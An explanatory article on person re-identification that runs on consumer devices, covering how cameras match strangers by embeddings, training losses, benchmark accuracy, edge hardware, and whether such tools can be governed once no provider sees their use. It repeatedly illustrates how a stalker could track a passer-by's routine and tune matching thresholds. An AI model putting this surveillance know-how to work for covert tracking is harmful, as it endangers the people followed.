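# On-Device Person Re-Identification: Tracking Strangers Without Naming Them, and Whether It Can Be Governed

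## What it means to recognize a stranger without a name

Person re-identification (re-ID) matches images of the same person across cameras or times without needing their name. Suppose a front-door camera films a woman walking past on Monday. When she walks past again on Thursday, the owner's phone shows an alert that the woman from Monday is back. The owner never entered her name, and the software has no way to look it up. It has only an embedding, a list of numbers computed from Monday's images, and the list from Thursday's images was close enough to count as a match.

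A phone, a home camera or a device paired with smart glasses can do all of this itself, running the model and keeping the results without sending anything to a company. Leaving out the woman's name protects her less than one might expect. A few weeks of these alerts would show the owner which days she passes and at what hour, which is all someone would need to wait for her on the sidewalk.

### Detecting, tracking, re-identifying, naming

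Everyday talk of cameras that "recognize people" conflates four tasks, and many products perform several of them in sequence. Following the same woman through all four makes them easier to tell apart.

Detecting a person means reporting that a human being is in the picture. When the woman steps into view, a camera with detection alone sends "person at the front door", the same message it would send for the mail carrier. The other tasks depend on detection. For example, Frigate, a program people run at home to manage their own cameras, has to detect a person before it can look for a face, according to its manual page *Face Recognition*.

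Tracking means following one person from frame to frame within a single video. The woman takes perhaps eight seconds to walk from the gatepost to the hedge, and tracking links those couple of hundred frames as one walk by one person. It relies on her position in one frame being close to her position in the next, so it ends when she leaves the picture.

Re-identifying a stranger means linking two sightings of her with a gap between them, such as Monday's and Thursday's at the same door, or one at the door and one at the garage. *Person Re-identification* (Zheng, Yang and Hauptmann, 2016) divides a practical surveillance system into detection, tracking and retrieval (the search through earlier images), and notes that most re-ID research covers only retrieval. Re-identification is harder on a camera in use, because the person in view may be new to the system. *Person detection and re-identification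 in open-world settings of retail stores* (Brkljač and Brkljač, 2025) counts a re-identification as successful if the software either matches the person to the right stored entry or creates a new entry for a newcomer. In its tests of a ready-made re-ID model on a small, cheap camera board, the hardest cases were people who turned while walking or who left the scene and came back. In these cases, the software created a second entry for someone it had already stored.

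Naming means linking the recognized person to a name or other civil identity. Blink's *AI Feature*, a help page from Amazon's home-camera brand, gives the example of "Person at Front Door" becoming "Chris at Front Door". On Blink cameras, naming is a separate, later step. Once the owner turns on the Known Faces feature, the system creates an "unnamed profile" in a library for anyone whose face is clearly visible, and the owner can name that profile later. Many faces will presumably never get a name. The label can also be a description. *Learn about familiar face detection*, Google's help page for its Nest cameras, suggests "mail carrier" as an example.

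In re-ID research, a person's "identity" is a label in a data set, such as "person 17"; *A Review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (Asperti, Fiorilla and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way. Privacy scholars use "re-identification" for any process that links anonymized data back to individuals, as *Emergent AI Surveillance* (Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo, 2025) explains. That process typically ends with a known person, whereas re-ID can start and finish without one. The older philosophical sense fits re-ID better. Zheng and colleagues quote Alvin Plantinga, who wrote in 1961 that to re-identify a thing is to identify it as "the same particular as one encountered on a previous occasion".

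### Hours apart or weeks apart

Short-term re-ID links sightings minutes or hours apart and assumes that the person is still wearing the same clothes. Nguyen and colleagues give airports and train stations as typical settings. Brkljač and Brkljač consider the same-clothes assumption fully justified in shops, since few customers change clothes during a visit. Long-term re-ID links sightings days or weeks apart, after the person has changed clothes and perhaps hairstyle.

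The difference is large enough that some sellers limit their products to short-term re-identification. Plumerai's product page, *Multi-Camera Re-Identification*, describes software that can run inside a camera and link a person's sightings over minutes or hours by clothing, posture and hairstyle, with no need for a face. Plumerai lists as out of scope people who have changed clothes, people in near-identical clothes such as school uniforms, and long gaps "such as the next day". It also says the software discards its descriptions of people after a limited window. By that account, the software would treat the woman from Monday as a new person on Thursday.

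Faces allow matches over much longer periods. Blink deletes an unnamed profile only if the system has not detected the person again for 30 days. Ring (2025), Amazon's doorbell-camera company, told the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that it deletes unnamed profiles if the person does not reappear within the customer's video storage period, which runs from 30 to 180 days. To apply these rules, both companies must compare new faces with the unnamed ones they already hold. They therefore already perform long-term re-ID on strangers, even though Blink's alert for someone it cannot name is just "Person". Sending "the woman from Monday is back" would require a different notification but no new recognition ability.

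A face has to be close and visible to be recognized. Blink puts the best range at half a meter to three meters, so a woman across the street may well go unrecognized. Clothing and build can be seen from farther away and from behind, so several home systems now combine them with the face. Google's Nest cameras use body size and clothing color when they cannot see the face. A home hub from eufy starts with a face the owner has added and then learns the body shape that goes with it, according to the company's *Why do I need to add a familiar face into HomeBase?*. Such systems can use the face to recognize someone from one day to the next, and the body when the face is turned away.

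Some people look much the same from one day to the next. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, gave the example of someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter and so has the same profile every day. Plumerai's exclusions reflect what the company considers reliable, but a match on clothing may well succeed the next morning for a person with one winter coat.

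### Where re-ID came from and what people use it for

The research grew out of multi-camera surveillance. Zheng and colleagues trace the term "re-identification" to a 2005 University of Amsterdam paper, subtitled "Have I seen this person before?", on tracking people who leave a camera's view and return. Re-ID became a task of its own in 2006, when Gheissari and colleagues matched 44 people across three cameras by their looks alone. *Evolution of ReID* (Bhuiyan, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gives the same two dates.

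Most current uses of re-ID are mundane. Plumerai describes a gardener who sets off 34 phone alerts in under an hour of mowing because the camera treats him as a new person each time he comes back into view. Re-ID merges those alerts into one. Shops use it to count each visitor only once and to see how long people stay in each part of the store. A security guard can click on a person in recorded footage and get every other clip showing that person.

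Police do this too, at a larger scale. According to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025), about 400 customers, including state and local police departments and universities, use Track, a tool from the video-analytics company Veritone. An officer specifies body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories, and Track assembles a timeline of the matching person across video feeds. Ryan Steelberg, Veritone's chief executive, said the idea began with the question of what to do where the law does not allow police to track faces. Wessler gave his example of the winter coat in response to this tool.

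None of these uses requires a name, and they all rely on the same matching step that would let a stalker know a particular woman has come by again. This makes the capability hard to restrict in software, because a rule that removed the match would also bring back the gardener's 34 alerts.

### What a provider can check

Most of the best-known AI services run on the provider's servers, so the provider can look at the requests customers send. This makes provider monitoring possible, which includes logs, automated classifiers and, as a last step, account bans.

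Microsoft describes how it monitors for abuse of the OpenAI models it hosts on its Azure cloud. Classifiers first score each request and answer for harmful content. A second system then checks how often harmful content appears in a customer's use over time, how severe it is, and whether the customer keeps trying to get around the safeguards. Another AI model may then review flagged material, or an authorized employee may do so in harder cases. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem, and it can suspend or end the customer's access. On its own service, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, which may include customers' requests, the model's responses and the classifiers' results.

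Suppose someone sends a hosted model a photograph of the street every morning and asks whether the woman in the green coat is in it. The provider receives the photographs and the question, and knows which account they came from. Each request looks innocent on its own, but thirty in a row might not. Microsoft's second step, reviewing requests over time, could catch them.

A company can watch how its service is used only if it runs the service on its own servers, and companies that do so differ in how much they watch. OpenAI lets approved customers keep their content out of its abuse logs, with exceptions such as images that its scans flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Ring matches faces in the cloud, but it answered "No" when the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked whether it could find every camera that had recorded a given face if police compelled it to.

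The precondition no longer holds when the model runs on the user's hardware. Frigate's face-recognition models need an internet connection once, to download, and then "work fully offline". If the man with the street photographs used such software, the comparison would run in his own house. No request would reach a server, so there would be nothing to log or classify, and the developers would have no account to close.

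Much consumer hardware falls between these two cases. Newer Nest cameras store face data in their own memory, but the feature requires Google's app and a paid subscription, so Google can change or withdraw it even if it cannot see the faces. In *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, the security blogger Buchodi (2026) found the parts for on-device face matching already on phones, in an app that Meta controls. A company can still control the software when the matching runs on the device, and that control gives a regulator more to work with.

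Engineers usually present on-device processing as a gain for privacy. Li, Qi and Geng (2025), in *One-Shot Knowledge Transfer for Scalable Person Re-Identification*, call it crucial for reducing the load on cloud servers and for ensuring "user privacy". It gives the people on camera some protection too, since no company holds a central store of their images that it could leak or hand over. But the user is the camera's owner, and for a woman walking past, on-device processing also means that no company can notice what the owner is doing. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), which discusses AI built into operating systems, argues that running a model locally determines where the computation happens but not whether the use of the information is justified.

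### Monitoring a use and governing it

On-device re-ID is "unmonitorable" only in the narrow sense that no provider sees the use. Other people may still find out. The woman may notice the man, a partner may see the alerts on his phone, or the police may seize the phone. The law can also apply without provider records. The maker of a crowbar has no record of what its customers pry open, but burglary is a crime. Enforcement then comes late, and only if someone notices the break-in.

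Before anyone can misuse a re-ID tool, someone has to train the model, and usually someone else builds it into a product and offers it for sale. Rules can apply at each of these steps without anyone monitoring how the tool is used, and some already do. Blink does not offer Known Faces in Illinois, Texas, Quebec or Portland, Oregon, "due to specific legislation", and no one had to inspect customers' libraries for that to happen.

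The Blink example makes this approach look somewhat better than it is, because Blink is a company with a brand, a subscription and a setting for the customer's location, and free software has none of these. Researchers have already met this difficulty with open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer cannot recall the parameters after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that anyone who has the model can trivially switch off safety tools that sit outside it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes tools to trace harmful models already in circulation, because it expects that prevention alone will not be enough. These documents mostly concern large general-purpose models. A re-ID model can be small enough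 to run inside a doorbell, which makes it even easier to copy and pass on.

The remaining question is how effective rules on making, selling, distributing and misusing such a tool can be by themselves when no company can see it being used.

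## How a device matches people, from camera frame to alert

A camera that re-identifies people runs a chain of programs, each working on the output of the one before. The first finds the people in a video frame, the second follows them from frame to frame, and the third crops them out of the picture. An embedding network then turns each crop into a list of numbers. The software combines the lists from one walk past the camera into a single description, searches the gallery for a similar one, and applies a threshold to decide whether the person has appeared before. Only the embedding network, which can be a file of a few megabytes, is specific to re-ID. The other parts are common in video and search software.

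Mistakes also carry over from one step to the next, and they do more damage here than in face recognition. Plumerai's *Making Multi-Camera ReID work when mistakes cascade* (2026) explains that pictures of one face produce embeddings that sit close together and far from everyone else's, so a face system usually recovers from an error. Embeddings based on clothing and build form looser groups that overlap, so an error in one step can go unnoticed long enough to cause another.

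### Finding a person and following them

The detector takes in one video frame and outputs a set of boxes, each with a score for how likely it is to contain a person. Anyone the detector misses never reaches the later steps. De Vargas Guterres, de León and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Detector Adaptation for Edge MOT*, measured how much detection matters by tracking pedestrians on a Jetson Nano, a cheap computer board, and changing only the detector. After they trained it further on 27,000 pictures of pedestrians, the tracking score rose from 16 to 51 out of a possible 100. That score falls with every missed person, false detection and swapped identity.

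Detectors also find people who are not there. Brkljač and Brkljač found that certain arrangements of objects in a shop triggered the person detector. The rest of the system, working as intended, then re-identified the false detection as the same customer in later frames.

Tracking links these boxes into tracklets, short runs of pictures that should each show one person. Simple trackers use a person's movement to predict where their box will appear next, and some also compare appearance. The tracker tested on a hobbyist computer in *Acceleration of Image Classification and Object Tracking* (Gao and Suto, 2025) compares appearance with a re-ID network, so a program described as only following people within one video may already contain a network that can recognize them later.

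Trackers fail mostly when people cross or disappear behind something. If a man with a dog briefly hides the woman at the gatepost and the tracker swaps their boxes, the rest of her tracklet consists of pictures of him. Such a mix-up soon shows when the device is matching faces, but it may not when it is matching two people in dark coats. Plumerai says it had to get its tracker's swap rate down to roughly half of what its face-recognition product needed. Dropping doubtful boxes would avoid some swaps but lose people who are half hidden. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026), which describes a system for detecting children in workplaces, favors a tracker that keeps those boxes for this reason.

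### From a picture to a list of numbers

The device crops the box out of the frame and resizes it to the embedding network's fixed input size, often 256 pixels high and 128 wide. A person across the street may fill far fewer pixels than that, and enlarging the image adds no detail. The crop can also include part of another person or a lot of background. The robot in *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026), which has to recognize the person it works with, removes the background first.

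The embedding network turns the crop into a fixed-length list of numbers. Intel's *Person Re-Identification*, a demonstration for developers, uses 256 numbers. LibreYOLO's *LibreReID osnet*, a set of small open networks, uses 512, and the chip maker Hailo uses 2,048. No single number stands for a trait such as "green coat" or "tall", and the device matches people by comparing whole lists.

The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists point in the same direction:

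similarity(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for lists at right angles. Most re-ID software scales every embedding to length 1 beforehand, so it only has to compute the top line.

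Take three embeddings with three numbers each:

- a = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the woman on Monday
- b = (0.8, 0.6, 0), the woman on Thursday
- c = (0, 0.6, 0.8), a neighbor

For example, the embeddings a = (0.6, 0.8, 0), b = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and c = (0, 0.6, 0.8) all have length 1. The similarity of a and b is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. The similarity of a and c is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48. With a threshold of 0.7, the software links a and b and keeps c separate. Real embeddings have more numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

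### Training on pictures of other people

An untrained network would give the woman and her neighbor lists that say nothing useful about who is who. Training changes the network's parameters until pictures of one person land close together and pictures of different people land far apart. Developers do this with a loss, a number that is high when the network gets the arrangement wrong, and adjust the parameters to bring it down. Brkljač and Brkljač describe the triplet loss as the standard choice in re-ID. It looks at three pictures at a time:

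L = max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + m)

Here A is a picture of someone (the "anchor"), P is another picture of the same person, and N is a picture of someone else. d is the distance between two embeddings, and m is a margin. The loss is zero when N is at least m farther from A than P is. Otherwise it is positive, and training moves P closer to A and N farther away.

The straight-line distance between example vectors a and b is 0.28, and between a and c it is 1.02. If a and b show the same woman and c shows the neighbor, then with a as anchor and a margin of 0.3, the loss is max(0, 0.28 − 1.02 + 0.3) = 0, and there is nothing to correct. If instead a and c show the same woman from the front and from the back, and b is a stranger in a similar coat, the loss is 1.02 − 0.28 + 0.3 = 1.04. The network has put the wrong pair close together, so the next adjustment pulls a and c toward each other and pushes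 b away. Training repeats this over many pictures; Hailo used 660,000.

The loss formula has no terms for clothes, faces or height, so the network learns whatever separates the people in its training pictures. If all the pictures of each person come from a single day, it will rely mostly on clothing. Long-term re-ID needs pictures of the same people in different outfits, and according to *The Early Bird Identifies the Worm* (2025), research on it emerged only recently, as large sets of such pictures became available. A developer could therefore train the same network with the same loss on different pictures and get a tool that matches people over a much longer period, and the two model files would look much alike.

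Networks also learn information they were not trained to extract. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) found that embeddings from several body-recognition networks revealed the person's gender, the viewing angle and which data set the picture came from. The face contributed to the networks' accuracy, and they could identify faces to some extent without any training on faces.

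The people in the training pictures play no part once the device is in use. LibreYOLO's networks, for example, come from models trained to sort pictures among a fixed set of people. Before release, LibreYOLO removes the final layer, which did the sorting, and keeps the layers beneath it. The remaining network contains no list of people and computes an embedding for anyone who walks past. Re-ID therefore works on a stranger from the first sighting, without anyone having to register her. Nguyen and colleagues found some of this ability even in models that had never been trained on pictures of people.

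### One description from many frames

A walk past the gate yields a few dozen embeddings, some of them bad because she is blurred or half hidden by the gatepost. The software therefore pools the embeddings of a tracklet into one description, in the simplest case by averaging them. The robot mentioned above stores the average and spread of each number in the embedding, and measures how far a new sighting falls from that distribution.

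Averaging has limited benefit because frames from the same second share the same light and angle. Twenty of them may describe the woman's left side very precisely but show little of how she looks from other angles. Plumerai therefore keeps an embedding only if it comes from a good picture and differs enough from those already kept. Its network has learned to encode picture quality in the embedding itself, which helps with this selection.

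Pooling also gives tracking errors a lasting effect. Suppose the tracker swaps boxes and the software averages a, the woman, with c, the neighbor. Compared directly, the two pictures score only 0.48, below the threshold of 0.7. Their average, scaled back to length 1, is about (0.35, 0.81, 0.46), and its similarity to both a and c is 0.86. From then on, the device will take either the woman or the neighbor for the same person.

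### Search, threshold and alert

The search compares the new description with each one in the gallery and returns the closest. This takes little computation, so a larger gallery slows a device down very little. Comparing a list of 512 numbers with 10,000 stored lists takes about five million multiplications, while running Hailo's embedding network on one picture takes about 890 million, by the company's own figure. *TransitReID* (2025), a system that records where bus passengers get on and off, spent about three seconds on each passenger, nearly all of it on computing the embeddings.

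A search always finds a closest entry, even for someone the camera has never seen, so the software checks that entry's score against a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the software adds the sighting to that entry, and otherwise it creates a new one. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 would put the neighbor and the woman in the same entry, while raising it to 0.97 would divide the woman's sightings between two entries.

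Both kinds of mistake make the gallery worse. A false match mixes a second person into someone's description, with the effect shown above for a and c. A false new entry splits one person's data across several records, so each contains less than it should. Plumerai's system goes back over the gallery to merge fragments and remove stale entries. The company considers this a core part of the system because errors will get through however good the earlier steps are.

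The last step is alerting the user. In the scheme Plumerai suggests to camera makers, if there has been another visitor recently, the camera spends up to five seconds checking for a match before it sends an alert about a newly detected person. If it finds a match, it updates the notification already on the phone. Otherwise, it sends a new one. If the camera mistakes a new visitor for an earlier one, such as the gardener, the owner gets no separate alert about the new visitor.

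How much a mistake matters depends on what the match is for. The Intel demonstration starts from one reference picture and marks only that person in later video. Someone using such a tool to watch for one woman doesn't need to maintain a gallery, and he could set a loose threshold and rule out false matches by glancing at each picture. A shop that wants a correct count of its customers has no one to check each match.

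### What fits on small hardware

Embedding networks vary widely in size. The larger models in re-ID research have from 86 million to more than 150 million parameters, according to *TE-TransReID*, a lighter 2025 design with 27.5 million. *OSNet*, a widely used small network, has 2.68 million in the version Qualcomm prepared for its chips. That version takes up 8.7 MB, or 3.6 MB with its numbers rounded to one byte each. On Qualcomm's recent top phone chips, it processes a picture of a person in roughly 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds. A crowd of thirty would take such a phone about 15 milliseconds at most, not counting the time to find them in the frame.

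Published systems from 2025 and 2026 run on much weaker machines than that, for ordinary purposes. *A Robust Monocular Person-Following System on Embedded Platforms* (Bardaro and Matteucci, 2025) describes a robot that keeps following one person. *Unleashing MLLMs on the Edge* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Qualcomm's small network, condensing a large model that handles both images and text into one that a compact computer can run.

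| System | Hardware | What it ran | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and Suto | Raspberry Pi 4B, a hobbyist computer | Detection, tracking with re-ID | 1.6 frames a second; about 21 with a plug-in accelerator |
| Brkljač and Brkljač | 61-gram camera board attached to a host computer | Detection, re-ID | About 4 to 12 frames a second |
| Bardaro and Matteucci | Smart camera and small accelerator on a robot | Detection, re-ID | 25 frames a second |
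| de Vargas Guterres and colleagues | Jetson Nano | Detection, tracking without re-ID | 3.5 frames a second |
| *Unleashing MLLMs on the Edge* | Compact edge computer | Embedding only | About 5 pictures a second |
| *TransitReID* | Jetson AGX Orin, a high-end embedded board | Re-ID of bus passengers | About 3 seconds per passenger |

The engineers mostly judge these figures against live video, at about 30 frames a second, and several fall short. Recognizing a passer-by needs a much lower rate. If the woman takes eight seconds to cross the picture, a device that handles four frames a second gets about thirty pictures of her, and even the unaided Raspberry Pi gets a dozen. The bus system is slow, but it only has to finish before the next stop.

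Power is no obstacle either, at least for a device that plugs into the wall. The Jetson Nano drew about 4.2 watts in total. Gao and Suto's accelerator added 2 to 2.5 watts while working, and used as little as a quarter of the energy per frame that the Raspberry Pi used alone. Intel began selling the accelerator at the end of 2018, so hardware good enough for this has been available for years, though versions of the supporting software released after March 2022 no longer work with it.

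The smallest published example identifies cattle. *Animal Re-Identification on Microcontrollers* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete matcher, including the gallery and the search, that runs on an Arduino board with 256 KB of working memory. Its network was shrunk to 84 KB, and its top answer was right as often as that of the full-size version on a computing cluster. The test was small, with only nine animals and pictures built into the program instead of coming from a camera, and results for cows with distinctive coats may not carry over to people in winter jackets. Still, it shows that the steps from embedding to search can fit on a chip far less capable than a phone's.

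Some systems do only part of the matching on the device. *Real-time person re-identification and tracking on edge devices with distributed optimization* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects people on small devices and computes the embeddings on a central server, where someone other than the camera's owner could keep logs. The system splits the work to spare weak hardware, but the server runs OSNet, which Qualcomm's phone chips can run in under a millisecond, so a phone with one of those chips may not need the server.

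Storage is even less of a limit. An embedding of 512 numbers at 4 bytes each takes about 2 KB, so 10,000 sightings take about 20 MB, roughly the size of a handful of phone photographs. If fifty people pass a front door each day, it takes 200 days to collect that many. Hailo's longer embeddings would need about 80 MB for the same number. The device can delete the pictures and still match people, because the search uses only the embeddings. No one has to delete old sightings to make room, so whoever writes or runs the software decides how long to keep them.

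### What Plumerai says its product does

Plumerai sells software to camera makers and says its products run in millions of devices, a figure that covers all its camera software, not just re-ID. Its April 2026 launch announcement for multi-camera re-ID describes a program small and fast enough to run on most cameras. Camera makers can also run it on a hub in the house, on a company's own servers or in the cloud.

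The software stores a file of about 5 KiB on the device for each person. This is larger than one plain embedding, but it describes a person rather than a single sighting. Cameras can pass these files to one another or to a central hub, so a garage camera can recognize someone first seen at the front door. According to the product description, a maker can use this to produce a single continuous clip of one person's path across several cameras, or to send a notice that the person who was outside is now inside the house. For business customers, the description mentions detecting loiterers.

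The exclusions follow from how the matching works. A change of clothes moves a person's embedding, perhaps past the threshold. Two guards in the same uniform can have embeddings as close together as a and b in the example. By the next day, clothes and lighting have usually changed. The software also doesn't link sightings in a camera's infrared night mode because, according to Plumerai, infrared video carries too little information about appearance to tell people apart.

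However, how long a time gap the software can bridge depends partly on its configuration. A camera can also save the file when it shuts down and load it again when it restarts.

Plumerai also says that its re-ID uses no "privacy-sensitive biometric data" and that makers can therefore deploy it anywhere. But its website says the software identifies people by "clothing and physique", and physique stays the same when a person changes clothes. Intel describes the same kind of data, drawn from clothing, build and cues to gait, as "biometric-adjacent" and tells developers to check privacy law and obtain consent. The networks that learned to use faces without face training are another reason to doubt Plumerai's description, although they were meant to recognize people by their bodies over longer periods, and Plumerai's network may behave differently. One could find out by testing whether it still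 matches people when their faces are blurred or their clothes are swapped.

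## How accurate the matching is

Published scores for re-ID range from 100 down to low single digits. Some of that spread comes from differences in network quality, but most comes from test conditions, above all whether people have changed clothes and whether the network was trained on pictures from the same cameras.

### One search, scored two ways

Researchers test a re-ID model by giving it a picture of a person, the query, and having it rank a gallery of stored pictures, some of which show the same person, from most to least similar. They know who is in every picture, so they can check the ranking, and they average the results over many queries. Market-1501, a standard test set, has 3,368 queries and 15,913 gallery images, including 2,798 distractors that match no query, according to *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking* (2026).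 *ANFI* (2026) reports an average of 21 gallery pictures per person.

Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top picture shows the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) looks at where all the correct pictures landed. For one search with K correct pictures, the average precision is

AP = (P(r₁) + P(r₂) + … + P(r_K)) / K

where r₁ is the rank of the first correct picture, r₂ the rank of the next, and so on, and P(r) is the share of the top r pictures that are correct. Averaging AP over all searches gives mAP, which papers report on a scale of 0 to 100.

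Suppose the gallery holds three pictures of the woman at the gate, and the model ranks them 1st, 3rd and 6th. The share of correct pictures is 1/1 through rank 1, 2/3 through rank 3 and 3/6 through rank 6. The average precision is the mean of these shares, (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72, while the search is a full success by rank-1 accuracy. If the model had ranked the same pictures 2nd, 3rd and 4th, the average precision would be (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.64, only a little lower, but the search would be a complete failure by rank-1 accuracy.

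Rank-1 is the more useful score for someone who wants to know whether a particular woman came by today, because one good match is enough. Someone reconstructing a month of her movements needs every picture of her, so mAP is more useful.

### People in the same clothes

Market-1501 has 32,668 pictures of 1,501 people from six cameras on the campus of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Researchers train on 751 of the people and test on the other 750, so the model is tested only on strangers. MSMT17 is larger and harder, with 126,441 pictures of 4,101 people from 15 cameras, indoors and outdoors, at different times of day and in different weather. Its test set includes 3,060 of those people.

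The best models rarely fail on Market-1501. CLASP, a model from *CLIP-Guided Adaptable Self-Supervised Learning for Human-Centric Visual Tasks* (2026), reached 97.1 rank-1 and 94.6 mAP in January 2026, meaning its top match was wrong in about 98 of 3,368 searches. On MSMT17 it scored 91.8 rank-1 and 78.8 mAP, and in September *DiffReID* (2026) reported nearly the same result, 91.2 and 79.0. Both are below the 87.2 mAP that *Multi-Grained Vision-Language Alignment for Domain Generalized Person Re-Identification* (2026) lists for PromptSG, a 2024 model that uses text as well as images. Asperti and colleagues had already described the benchmarks as almost saturated. An old model is therefore about as good as a new one at matching people in unchanged clothes, and anyone who wants this ability can use what is already public.

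The top scores come from networks too large for most cameras to run comfortably, so the small ones matter more here. *Intra-Class Diversity Loss for Person Re-Identification* (Zhou and Chen, 2026) collects scores for both kinds, including OSNet, which Qualcomm prepared for phones.

| Network | Parameters | Market-1501 (rank-1 / mAP) | MSMT17 (rank-1 / mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSNet | about 2.5 million | 94.8 / 84.9 | 78.7 / 52.9 |
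| TE-TransReID | 27.5 million | 94.8 / 87.7 | 85.7 / 66.2 |
| CLASP, largest version | 91 million | 97.1 / 94.6 | 91.8 / 78.8 |

On the easier test, OSNet's rank-1 accuracy is about two points lower than that of a network 36 times its size. On the harder test, its rank-1 accuracy is 13 points lower and its mAP is 26 points lower. A small network can therefore detect whether someone came by nearly as well as a large one when the cameras and weather are similar, but it is much worse at finding every picture of that person across varied scenes.

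*Person Re-ID in 2025* (Balasubramanian, 2026) compared 11 models on nine datasets. General-purpose image models that had never been trained on re-ID did very badly, even when they were large. One with 671 million parameters scored 1.3 mAP on Market-1501, while OSNet scored 83.6.

Many papers also report scores on DukeMTMC-reID, which has 36,411 pictures of 1,404 people from eight cameras at Duke University. Duke took the dataset offline in 2019, after criticism that people walking across its campus had not agreed to appear in public surveillance data, but other people already had copies. In 2026, Balasubramanian tested on it in January, *AIDA-ReID* used it in May with a note that the use was "strictly for academic research", *DiffReID* trained and tested on it in September, and Zhou and Chen did so in November. Researchers still routinely use it seven years after the withdrawal, which is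 a bad sign for any plan that relies on recalling re-ID data or models after release.

### After a change of clothes

Two datasets dominate clothes-changing re-ID. PRCC has 33,698 pictures, taken by three cameras, of 221 people who each wear two outfits. LTCC has about 17,000 pictures of 152 people who each wear two to 14 outfits. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) describes the three ways researchers score matching on such data. In the clothes-changing mode, the query and the correct gallery pictures show different outfits. In the same-clothes mode they show the same outfit, and in the general mode the gallery includes both kinds of picture.

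*MINER* (Nir, Strugo and Shamir, 2026) reports the best recent results. On the PRCC dataset, its method put the right person first in every search when people wore the same clothes (100.0 rank-1, 99.4 mAP). When they changed clothes, it did so in about three searches in four (74.5 rank-1, 70.0 mAP). The people are the same in both tests, so clothing probably explains most of the drop.

LTCC is harder still. In the clothes-changing mode, MINER scored 60.2 rank-1 but only 34.4 mAP, so it often ranks one picture of the right person first but the others much lower. In the general mode, where the gallery includes some matching outfits, it scored 93.8 rank-1 and 67.7 mAP.

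These scores come from a method built for the purpose, and an ordinary re-ID network does far worse. CLIP-ReID scored 95.5 rank-1 on Market-1501 in the *Multi-Grained Vision-Language Alignment* comparison, but only 17.5 on PRCC with changed clothes when Nir and colleagues tested it. Their method, MINER, changes which pictures the network trains on. Each training batch combines different people who look alike with pictures of the same person in outfits that look as different as possible, so relying on clothes produces errors that training then corrects. This requires labels for each outfit and at least two outfits per person. MINER raised CLIP-ReID's rank-1 on PRCC from 17.5 to 29.0, and reaching 74.5 took a better starting network.

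The best rank-1 scores on PRCC and LTCC have each risen by about 20 points in four years. CAL, a 2022 method in the same comparison, scored 55.2 on PRCC and 40.1 on LTCC. Some of that gain did not require larger networks. HPL, a 2025 method, scored 74.3 on PRCC with ResNet-50, a widely used network of about 25 million parameters, and nearly matched MINER, which uses a far larger one. On LTCC, the best ResNet-50 method in the table reached only 47.5. So a mid-sized network can handle two outfits filmed under controlled conditions, but larger networks still seem to do better with real wardrobes.

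Some of this accuracy comes from face recognition. *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit, 2026) reports that SapiensID, one of the leading clothes-changing models, uses the face whenever it is visible. The paper also shows that a model's score on one clothes-changing dataset is a poor guide to its score on another. SapiensID scores 72.6 mAP on PRCC and 17.8 on LTCC, while DIFFER scores 64.7 and 31.6.

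Body shape alone can carry a lot of information, though, at least over a short time. Nir and colleagues also entered a 2026 competition in which the camera pointed straight down, hiding faces, and people kept the same clothes. Their rank-1 was 99.8 with color pictures and 97.2 with depth pictures, which record distance but not color.

### On a camera the model has never seen

Every home camera is new to the model, since nobody trained the network on pictures from that particular gate. Researchers imitate this by training on one dataset and testing on another. The model in *Multi-Grained Vision-Language Alignment for Domain Generalized Person Re-Identification* was designed to survive the move, and still lost a great deal:

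| Tested on | Trained on the same dataset (rank-1 / mAP) | Trained on the other dataset (rank-1 / mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 94.9 / 88.2 | 82.7 / 59.5 |
| MSMT17 | 89.0 / 72.2 | 56.8 / 27.6 |

The drop is much larger in one direction. A network trained on 15 cameras in all weathers does tolerably well on six campus cameras, but one trained on the campus cameras fails nearly half the time on the other 15. Training on more datasets helps somewhat, and the same model reached 63.1 rank-1 and 34.5 mAP on MSMT17 after training on three others. Methods have also improved steadily. In 2020, QAConv, trained on Market-1501, reached 22.6 rank-1 and 7.0 mAP on MSMT17.

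Small networks seem to lose the most accuracy on datasets they weren't trained on. In Balasubramanian's tests, OSNet, trained on Market-1501, scored 83.6 mAP on that dataset but only 3.4 on MSMT17. He takes this as a sign that so small a network had over-specialized in one dataset. His comparison with a larger network, CLIP-ReID, can't quite settle that, because the two were trained on different images. But *DiffReID* lists a score of 23.0 on MSMT17 for CLIP-ReID trained on Market-1501. CLIP-ReID is 35 times larger than OSNet and kept far more of its accuracy, though its score was still more than two-thirds below the 75.8 it reaches when trained on MSMT17.

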